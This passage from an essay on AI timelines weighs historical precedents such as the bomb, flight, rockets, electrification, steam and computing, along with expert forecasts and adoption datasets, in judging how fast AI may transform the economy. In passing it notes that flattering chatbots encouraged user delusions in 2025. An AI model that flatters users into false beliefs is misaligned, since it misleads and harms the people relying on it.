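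Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. Others in the same survey, asked when every occupation could be automated, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were giving numbers they had no way to estimate. Readers of the essay pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for several particular occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later, but the estimates look unreliable under either explanation.

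Another reader offered a more charitable interpretation of the experts' "fifty years". Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the expected wait stays at fifty years until the breakthrough comes. It is a mistake to take that estimate to mean that the breakthrough won't come in the next ten years. A forecaster who says "fifty years" two years beforehand has made no error, provided they would also give the breakthrough about a 4 percent chance of happening within two years and 18 percent within ten.

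### AI and the 1930s

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) directly compare AI with nuclear physics. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day, and that J. Robert Oppenheimer and others eventually recognised the dual nature of their work. They write that AI today "is at a similar stage."

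It isn't clear which stage Hendrycks and colleagues mean. The moonshine speech came almost twelve years before the first bomb, while Oppenheimer was running a weapons laboratory in the last two or three of those years. The rest of their description fits the later date better. They note that the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 percent of American GDP, and that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. Nobody was spending on that scale on nuclear research in 1933. They mainly use the comparison to argue for deterrence and for controls on AI chips like those on uranium, and they prefer it to the comparison with electricity, which doesn't convey the danger to national security. The danger is a reason to take AI seriously, but it has no bearing on how fast AI will mature.

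An essay in UnHerd makes a more careful argument from the same period. In 1933, Frederick Soddy thought people would release atomic energy and Rutherford thought they wouldn't. The essay argues that an educated person who didn't know the physics could not overrule either man, so the reasonable position was to be unsure and somewhat afraid. It compares this disagreement to the one between Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who fear that AI could kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, who calls that ridiculous. This argument does not depend on a timetable or on Rutherford having been typical.

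The same essay suggests that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic in one respect. In 2017 he predicted that, until AGI arrived, people would never be able to call it imminent without fear of looking foolish. By 2025 the writer in UnHerd could find nobody at the AI companies who expected AGI to take more than ten years, and Hendrycks and colleagues stated without argument that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence. LeCun's dissent shows that there was still no agreed sign that AGI was near, but it had become respectable to discuss the possibility.

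### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Rutherford certainly used the word "moonshine" in September 1933, but reports differ on what he applied it to. *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), had him dismissing anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power. *Nature* reported that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), citing the New York newspapers, gives a more cautious wording, in which he was speaking of what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". But *Lord Rutherford of Nelson, His 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2008) quotes another talk from 1933 in which he said that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to any commercial purpose.

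Rutherford was right about the method under discussion. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released. In 1936 Rutherford told an audience that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy. Fission, combined with a material to slow the neutrons down, later made this possible.

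The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, goes further. He thinks Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone it. A little evidence supports this. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes Rutherford's fear that the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace, and in 1916 he said publicly that he hoped it would not be. Around 1930 he also told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's defence committee, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues cannot decide whether he meant it or was just making conversation. They also cite a 1922 letter in which he told an old friend that he slept soundly, because if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. He was unlikely to keep up a public pose in a private letter to a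 friend, so he probably did doubt that atomic energy was feasible, with a reservation about neutrons that the popular story leaves out.

The evidence that Szilard had his idea "the very next day" is weaker still. Szilard gave more than one version of the timing. According to Badash and colleagues, he first took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles, which could not have worked, and turned to neutrons only after Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

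Fermi's "ten percent" comes from Szilard, who recalled it decades later. Around 1 February 1939, Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction in uranium, and Isidor Rabi took the message to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, which he put at ten percent, that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

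Yudkowsky describes this as 90 percent confidence, three years before the first pile, that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That is a fair reading of Fermi's ten percent estimate, but Fermi gave it days after he heard of fission and before anyone had measured the neutrons. He started his own experiment, and by mid-March he had seen the neutrons and was on his way to Washington to brief the Navy. His doubt had lasted about six weeks. It is harder to say whether it was unreasonable. Fermi later stressed that slightly fewer neutrons could have made a chain reaction impossible. This was true of natural uranium in graphite, but pure uranium-235 has neutrons to spare, so ten percent does look low.

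*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats Fermi's answer as a gut reaction with no physics behind it. It says his defenders invent arguments for him, such as that the Earth would already have exploded if chain reactions were possible. At least one physicist did reason that way. Badash and colleagues report that Otto Frisch, when a colleague suggested a chain reaction to him in early 1939, concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that fission released too few neutrons. A year later Frisch helped write the memorandum that showed how to build a bomb. The supplement also says that Fermi wanted to publish and lost the argument. He actually agreed to a delay, and publication went ahead, as he had wanted, after a French team published first. American physicists did not manage to keep their results secret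 until mid-1940.

Yudkowsky also mentions a story that Fermi said in 1940 that useful nuclear power was fifty years off. He admits that he lost the reference, so the story should not count as evidence.

Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" is the best attested of these remarks, because he admitted it himself. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* quotes him saying at a dinner in France in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". In another account he said only that flight would not come within their lifetimes, and Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, which is the version Time printed. Wilbur made the remark after a disappointing summer in which the brothers' new glider had produced much less lift than they expected from the published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift themselves,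 and they flew in 1903, 48 years sooner than he had predicted.

All three men were doubtful, but none of them held a settled expert view that events then overturned, and they did not speak for their fields. Badash and colleagues collect four decades of opinions on atomic energy, which vary widely. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky called it inevitable, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. In January 1933, remarks by the president of MIT produced the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". Lev Landau said in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction that is started by neutrons and releases more of them, "one is all set". Niels Bohr thought in 1936 that the more physicists learned, the more remote the goal became. J. B. S. Haldane expected success eventually, but only after people had travelled to the Moon. Most of the optimists were right by luck, since they were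 counting on better versions of known processes and none of them predicted fission.

Once fission was known, there was fairly clear warning that a bomb might be possible. Oppenheimer first argued at a blackboard that fission was impossible, but he saw the evidence a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs. American newspapers discussed uranium explosives through the spring of 1939, and British, French, German and Soviet scientists took up the question within months. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. Most physicists misjudged the date, assuming that if anyone built a bomb, it would be the next generation. In April 1939 Bohr said that making one "would take the entire efforts of a country". He was close to right about the effort, but he took it as a reason to expect no bomb.

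### Aircraft and rockets

Flight and rocketry moved at least as fast as nuclear physics, and in both cases the improvement is easy to measure.

| Year | Machine | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 260 metres in 59 seconds |
| 1905 | Wright Flyer III | 39 kilometres in 39 minutes |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy | 3,040 kilometres in 16 hours |
| 1944 | Messerschmitt Me 262 (jet) | about 870 kilometres an hour |
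| 1926 | Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket | 12 metres high, 2.5 seconds |
| 1942 | V-2 | about 85 kilometres high |
| 1957 | Sputnik's launcher | 84 kilograms into orbit |
| 1969 | Saturn V | about 45 tonnes towards the Moon |

The longest of the Wrights' four flights on 17 December 1903 covered 260 metres of ground, but against a wind so strong that American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* puts the distance through the air at over half a mile. Less than two years later the Wrights could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour. Hardly anyone noticed, which Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, blames on incredulity in the press. *Scientific American* dropped its doubts only in May 1908, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and Smithsonian Magazine's *To Fly* dates general recognition to Wilbur's flight over Manhattan in 1909. This supports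 Yudkowsky better than the remark about fifty years does, because more than four years after the Wrights first flew, well-informed people still doubted that anyone could.

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Whitten Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland. They flew nearly 12,000 times as far as the 1903 flight had fifteen and a half years earlier, which means that distance had doubled about every fourteen months. Much of that growth came at the start, with a 150-fold gain by 1905. Aeroplanes did not begin carrying paying passengers across the Atlantic until 1939. In August of that year the first jet aircraft flew, in Germany, nine years after Frank Whittle had applied for a patent on a jet engine in Britain. By the summer of 1944 both countries had jets in service.

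The rocket that Goddard launched from a field in Massachusetts in March 1926 landed 56 metres away. Six years earlier, *The New York Times* had mocked him for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum. The German army funded the next great advance, the V-2, which could carry a one-tonne warhead about 320 kilometres and began hitting London in September 1944. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon less than twelve years later. Roser (2023) points out in *Technology over the long run* that only 66 years separate the Wrights' first flight from the Moon landing, so many people lived through both.

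However, the bomb's 32 years run from a novelist's speculation to a first working device, whereas the histories of flight and rockets usually begin with the first working device. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, so the aeroplane took 104 years if we count from the idea, as we do for the bomb. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how a rocket could reach space in 1903, and the first satellite went up 54 years later. All of these technologies improved very fast for a few decades once they worked at all, though supersonic travel and Moon landings later stalled.

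### How much an expert's doubt is worth

Suppose someone gives a technology a 10 percent chance of arriving within five years and then learns that a leading expert calls it decades away. How far the estimate should fall depends on how often experts say this when the technology is close. If they say it in 95 of every 100 cases where the technology is far off and in 70 of every 100 where it is close, the estimate should fall only to about 7.6 percent. If they say it in 20 of every 100 close cases instead, the estimate should fall to about 2.3 percent.

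The cases of Fermi and Wright show that experts do make such mistakes, but not whether the number is nearer 20 or 70, because people rarely retell the cases where an expert said "decades" and it did take decades. Yudkowsky grants that there were many of these, and that people who called flight decades away were often right. The physicists of 1939 are better evidence than any single remark, because there were many of them and they left records. They recognised within weeks that a bomb was possible, but most of them still thought it was much further off than it was. This suggests that experts' doubts about timing deserve less weight than their doubts about whether something can be done.

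A technology can therefore go from speculation to transforming war or travel within one career, and expert doubt is weak evidence that AI will not do the same. But nuclear weapons, aircraft and rockets are famous partly because they succeeded quickly, so they do not show that such speed is likely for promising technologies in general. The weakness of expert doubt is also not evidence that AI will develop this quickly. In the example above, expert doubt lowers the estimate from 10 percent to 7.6 percent even if experts are wrong most of the time, and more examples of mistaken experts could not raise it above 10 percent.

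## The case that general-purpose technologies need generations

New York and London had electric generating stations by 1881. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* recounts that almost twenty years later there was still hardly any sign that they had made businesses more efficient. The large gains in American factories came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first stations opened. Engineers improved the aeroplane and the rocket very quickly once they had a working machine, but electricity is the standard example of how long everyone else can take to make good use of a new technology. People who expect AI to need several decades rely heavily on this example.

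The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990). (A dynamo is an electric generator.) He wanted to explain why productivity was growing so slowly despite rapid invention in microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology. He argued that electricity had gone through the same phase. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rebuilt the factory around many motors, which brought large gains but took a generation.

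### From shafts to motors

A steam-powered factory of the 1880s usually had one large engine. It turned a steel shaft about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts from this "line shaft" turned shorter shafts, and belts from those turned the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reports that a large plant could contain thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of drip oilers, which workers had to fill every day.

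The whole system turned from morning to night, even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. Machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts, whatever order the work went in. Owners stacked the floors to keep the shafts short and ran belts between floors through holes in the ceilings, which helped fires spread.

At first, factory owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. By 1895 a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had installed motors in its basement beside the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use cheap power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. Small workshops had more to gain, because a small steam engine burned about five times as much coal per unit of power as a large one. Printers were among the first to switch, partly because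 they needed clean power at a steady speed.

Factories next divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady in New York used 43 motors, each driving about 120 feet of shafting on average, and could shut down one workshop without stopping the rest. Finally, engineers removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor, so a failed motor stopped only one machine. Factories could then arrange their machines in the order the work moved through them. With no shafts overhead, there was room for cranes, and the roof could be lighter. Firms also no longer had a reason to stack the floors, so they built long single-storey plants.

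Factories were slow to adopt electric motors even though the idea was available early. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding argued to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that factories should break up their long shafts and give each group of machines its own motor. Almost thirty years later, motors supplied just over half of factory power, and Devine found that some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

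David attributed much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose a mill spends $50,000 a year on wages, fuel and repairs, and a new electric mill could do the same work for $44,000. If the new mill costs $100,000 to build and the owner borrows at 6 percent, the $6,000 in annual interest cancels the saving, so the owner does better to wait until the old mill wears out. Someone who has to build a mill anyway will choose the electric one. If mills last forty years, only about one in forty needs replacing each year, so electrification takes decades even when every owner makes a sensible choice.

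Factories also had to wait for the power companies. In 1909, nearly two-thirds of the motor capacity in American factories ran on electricity the factories generated themselves, according to the census figures Atack and Bateman collected in *Power in manufacturing*. Purchased electricity overtook self-generated electricity only between 1914 and 1919.

The figures in the table below come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The last two columns are indexed so that 1879 equals 100.

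| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent in the 1910s and 72 percent in the 1920s. Factories made 64 percent more goods in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 percent fewer hours of work. The last column is perhaps the best evidence for David's explanation. Manufacturers had been getting less and less output from each dollar of buildings and equipment for forty years, but in the 1920s this suddenly reversed, as one would expect if they had learned to arrange their equipment better.

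The timing does not prove that motors were the cause. Devine also cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who found that large firms under professional managers matured in the same years. Henry Ford cut the time from iron ore to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 in the early 1920s, partly by taking over mines and railways. Atack and Bateman's figures show horsepower per worker rising by nearly half in that decade, so some of the gain came from using more power rather than using it better. Electric motors made much of the reorganisation possible, but they do not account for the whole 72 percent.

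### Steam's first century

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Its piston moved up and down, which suited a pump but could not smoothly turn a wheel. It also burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines. Some factory owners used the engine to pump water uphill so that it could run down over a water wheel. James Watt patented a much more efficient engine in 1769, and later improvements let it turn machinery directly, but it was still too heavy to move itself. The first steam locomotives used high-pressure engines developed in the early 1800s, about ninety years after Newcomen's pump.

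Even then, steam did little for the British economy as a whole. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated its effect using growth accounting. For each period, he multiplied the growth in steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income, then added the savings from cheaper steam power. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year, but steam engines earned only 0.1 percent of national income, so their spread added 0.004 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. Cheaper power added about the same amount.

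On these estimates, all the steam engines in Britain raised output per worker by about 1 percent over the seventy years to 1830. Water wheels supplied as much power as steam until that date. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engineers then learned to build boilers that could safely hold much higher pressures, and by 1870 the price had fallen to £8. Between 1850 and 1870, steam engines and railways together raised output per worker by almost 8 percent. Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years, and the version published a year later, Crafts (2004), puts the peak at about 100 years after it. The peak period began about 140 years after Newcomen's engine.

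Growth accounting leaves out some benefits, such as the freedom to move a factory from a riverbank to a city. Crafts thinks these also came mostly after 1850, so including them would make the delay look longer. Railways are a partial exception. Britain's first major line opened in 1830, the main routes were in place by the early 1850s, and their contribution to growth peaked within forty years of the opening. So a single application can mature within one working life even when the underlying technology takes several.

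Steam also had some effects that were hard to predict. Farmers and hauliers in the United States bought more horses after the railways came, because goods still had to travel between the station and the farm. An 1860 census report called the increase extraordinary. Tractors replaced the horses only in the twentieth century, and they ran on internal combustion engines because steam engines were too heavy for soft ground.

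### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than before. David's paper on electricity, published three years later, implied that people should be patient.

Output per hour in American business grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.4 percent a year from 1996 to 2001. The table compares computing's contribution to this growth with steam's contribution to earlier productivity growth. Both sets of figures come from Crafts, who took the American figures from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

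| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to productivity growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecoms in the US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Computing's contribution rose by 0.92 points between the last two periods, enough to account for the whole acceleration. The payoff came about 25 years after the first microprocessor (1971) and about 50 years after the electronic computers of the 1940s.

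The table also makes Solow's remark look less puzzling. Computing was already adding nearly twice as much to growth in the 1970s and 1980s as steam did in its best twenty years. Part of that difference comes from the way American statisticians adjust for the improving quality of computers, but Crafts estimates that this accounts for only about 0.2 points. An earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001), suggested that the real paradox was why economists had expected so much so soon. The growth figures weaken the idea that computers had no economic effect until 1995. Computers had a moderate effect at first, which other things hid, and a large effect later.

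### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may also come from how statisticians measure productivity. When a firm buys a computer, statisticians record an investment. When its staff spend a year redesigning the business around the computer, statisticians record wages but usually no new asset, although the firm may have gained something just as valuable. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows that this makes productivity look lower than it is while firms are adopting a new technology, and higher than it is later.

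Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and each makes one unit of goods a year. For four years, five of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new technology. In the fifth year the new methods are ready, all 100 workers go back to making goods, and the firm makes 2 percent more than before.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Goods made | Measured growth in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
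| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | −5% |
| 2 to 4 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0% |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 102 | +7.4% |

Measured productivity fell, stayed flat for three years and then rose by 7.4 percent to above where it began, which gives the curve its J shape. The workers were actually as productive as ever in the first four years, but five of them were making an asset that nobody counted. By the fifth year, that asset had taken 20 worker-years to build and was returning two units a year, or 10 percent. The firm had more resources by then but used them no more efficiently than before.

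Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the size of these hidden assets. If a firm's market value rises by much more than a dollar for every dollar it spends on computers, they infer that it has also built something that isn't on its books. After including hidden assets related to computer hardware and software, they find that American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. This method can mislead, because a firm can also be worth more than its equipment when it has little competition or when investors are overexcited.

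The J-curve explains why a general-purpose technology would mature slowly. It also weakens the case for slow maturity a little, because a technology may be doing more good than the statistics show. But the delay is at least partly real, since the firm in the example sells 5 percent less for four years.

It is also hard to tell from the J-curve what is happening in the early years, because the figures would look the same until year 5 if the five workers were wasting their time. This problem now applies to AI, since Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers see American output per worker rising while the efficiency of the whole economy barely grows, as in the mid-1990s.

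### AI as normal technology

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it, and that nobody should expect it to skip the steps that other technologies went through. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

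Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They later split adoption in two, making four stages. Narayanan's World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each. Researchers develop large language models, and a company builds one into a program for writing code. Individuals then learn to make simple apps with it. In the last stage, which Narayanan calls adaptation, software becomes extremely personalised. Adaptation can require new laws or new kinds of organisation, so it is usually the slowest stage. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that, on this view, research also depends on experience from the later stages, so a laboratory can't get far ahead of them on its own.

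If the stages happen one after another, the slowest mostly determines the total time. Suppose a bank needs AI that can judge loan applications. Researchers take a year to develop the method, a software company takes another year to turn it into a product, and the bank and its regulators take eight years to change their rules. If research becomes ten times faster, the total falls only from ten years to a little over nine.

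This is why Narayanan and Kapoor do not think the speed of AI research settles much. Many people found their argument more convincing after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published the next month, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called this strange, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their argument.

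The guide also argues that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the size of the release is weak evidence of how many use it or what for. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Among American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

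The ChatGPT example also supports the opposite conclusion. GPT-5 introduced automatic model selection, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account the use of reasoning models then rose dramatically. The obstacle was an awkward menu, and one software update removed most of it. Some of the barriers to AI are probably like that, and others are more like air traffic control. Which kind is more common matters a great deal, but we can't learn that from the history of factories. An office doesn't have to be rebuilt to start using AI, so the comparison with electricity has to be based on changes in habits, rules and organisation.

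The general argument also doesn't establish the timetable. Narayanan and Kapoor say the core of their view is the causal claim that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it. They say many readers find this almost too obvious to need stating. But someone could accept that claim and still expect deployment to take five years. Expecting it to take decades also requires believing that the obstacles lie outside the AI systems and that better AI won't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor do believe this, and they give it as their reason for doubting that self-improving AI would change the timetable, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. Their opponents reply that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of deploying itself.

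### Other precedents, and effects that come sooner

By mid-2026, commentators were citing electrification so often that the economist Paul Krugman thought the analogy needed a warning. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) calls electrification a good example because it helped economists predict that computers would be slow to raise productivity. But he would give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity rose greatly after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the computer boom faded disappointingly early after the gains of the 1990s and 2000s. In an older column, Krugman compared productivity growth over successive 25-year periods and found no big boom after the internet arrived.

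Both episodes undermine the idea, drawn from the history of electricity, that a large gain will come if we wait long enough, but neither suggests that AI will mature quickly. The postwar boom also shows that productivity can surge without a new general-purpose technology, so it is risky to date a technology's maturity from productivity figures.

A more serious objection is that people care about more than productivity. In 1841 the British used the steamship *Nemesis* to attack along Chinese rivers in the First Opium War, when steam was still adding only about 0.2 percentage points a year to British growth. In 1944 British codebreakers were using an electronic computer, Colossus, against German army ciphers, 43 years before Solow remarked that computers weren't showing up in the productivity statistics. An armed force may need only a few working machines and will pay almost any price for them,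 so it doesn't have to wait until they are cheap enough for commercial use.

Defenders of the slow view can answer with an argument from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Ding argues that in past technological revolutions, whether great powers gained or lost ground depended more on how well they spread a technology through their economies than on whether they invented it first. That may well be true of national power over several decades, but a new technology can decide a battle much sooner, as it did against the Chinese war junks.

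Social effects can also come before the economic gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that British wages stagnated for about half a century during the industrial revolution, while industry grew. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They say that powerful technologies from the car to social media have changed society in ways nobody predicted, and that AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage had already surprised most observers in 2025. AI may also have begun to affect jobs. Esposito and Zhang cite a finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI, mostly where AI does the work itself instead of helping people do it.

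## The case for counting many technologies instead of picking one

Forecasts of how fast AI will mature depend on the precedent chosen, with the atomic bomb suggesting a fast timetable and the factory motor a slow one. Some researchers have therefore collected a dozen or more cases instead of relying on one. A sample makes it harder to choose the precedent that suits one's argument, and it shows how widely the cases differ. But researchers still have to decide which technologies to include and what to measure, and the answer can depend heavily on those decisions.

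### Thirteen technologies on one clock

Gross and colleagues wanted to know how soon a new technology could make a real difference to carbon emissions. For each of 13 technologies, they looked up the years when someone first tested it in a laboratory, when it went on sale (or first supplied the grid commercially), and when its use reached 20 percent of its peak.

| Technology | Where | Invention | First sale | Wide use | Years in all |
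|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | World | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine | UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED light bulb | UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | over 24 |
| Video recorder | UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery | World | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone | US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
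| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television | US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power | Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car | US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median is 32 years, and the range runs from 20 to 69. With 13 technologies ranked by time, the median is the seventh, so the 32 years is the figure for a single technology, the compact fluorescent light bulb in Britain. Gross and colleagues counted LED bulbs as taking 24 years, although LEDs made up only 0.6 percent of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. Without LEDs, the median would be 35.5 years.

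Power stations took longer than things people buy for themselves, with a median of 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity and 27 for the other nine technologies. One likely reason is that power stations last for decades, so utilities, like David's mill owners, have little incentive to replace one that still works. Products that replaced existing ones, such as flat televisions, had a median of 27 years, against 35.5 for products that created a new market. But these groups contain only four or five technologies each, and some of the dates reflect local politics. Japan and France bought the first large combined-cycle gas turbines in 1970, but European rules restricted burning gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990. Once the restriction ended, the turbines took only five years to reach wide use in Britain.

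The car's 69 years surprised Gross and colleagues, who knew how quickly Americans had taken to driving. The figure is high because the number of vehicles kept growing until 2014, when American households had 258 million. Twenty percent of that peak is about 52 million, which the country reached in 1954. By then there was already roughly one vehicle for every three Americans, and hardly anyone would have called the car a new technology. Much of the later growth came from a larger and richer population. The same rule makes young technologies look fast. If use is still rising, Gross and colleagues treat the latest figure as the peak, so the technology reaches 20 percent of it earlier than it would reach 20 percent of the true peak.

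The median equals the 32 years from Wells's novel to the bomb only by coincidence, since the light bulb's 32 years run from a laboratory test to use in millions of homes. Gross and colleagues' method gives 39 years for nuclear technology, from 1941 until France had built a fifth of its eventual nuclear capacity.

AI's place in the table depends mostly on which year counts as its start. Nearly half of employed American adults already use generative AI for their jobs, so by that measure AI has passed 20 percent of its peak use, even if every worker eventually uses it. If AI began with AlexNet in 2012, it reached 20 percent in at most 14 years, faster than anything in the table. If it began in 1956, when it became a research field, it took almost 70 years, about as long as the car. However, using a chatbot occasionally is a much smaller commitment than buying a car or building a wind farm.

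The sample has two limits that matter for AI. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that succeeded, in countries that mostly adopted them early, so the table leaves out failures and other countries' longer adoption lags. The sample also includes products such as the video recorder, which is not a general-purpose technology. For larger changes, they cite estimates of 43 to 66 years for whole technological revolutions, such as steam railways or electricity and steel, and of 80 to 130 years for new groups of energy technologies to dominate the world market. Someone who thinks AI resembles electrification should probably start from those figures instead of 32 years.

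### Sudden jumps in 38 trends

A technology can also surprise people by improving suddenly. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies how AI might develop, collected such cases in a survey it updated until 2021. It took 38 measures of technological progress, from building height to the temperature at which materials superconduct, and extended each past trend forward. It counted a new record as a discontinuity if it was at least ten years ahead of the trend. Ten events put a measure more than a century ahead, and this result didn't depend on fine judgements about the earlier trend.

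| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 100 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
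| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Temperature | 140 |

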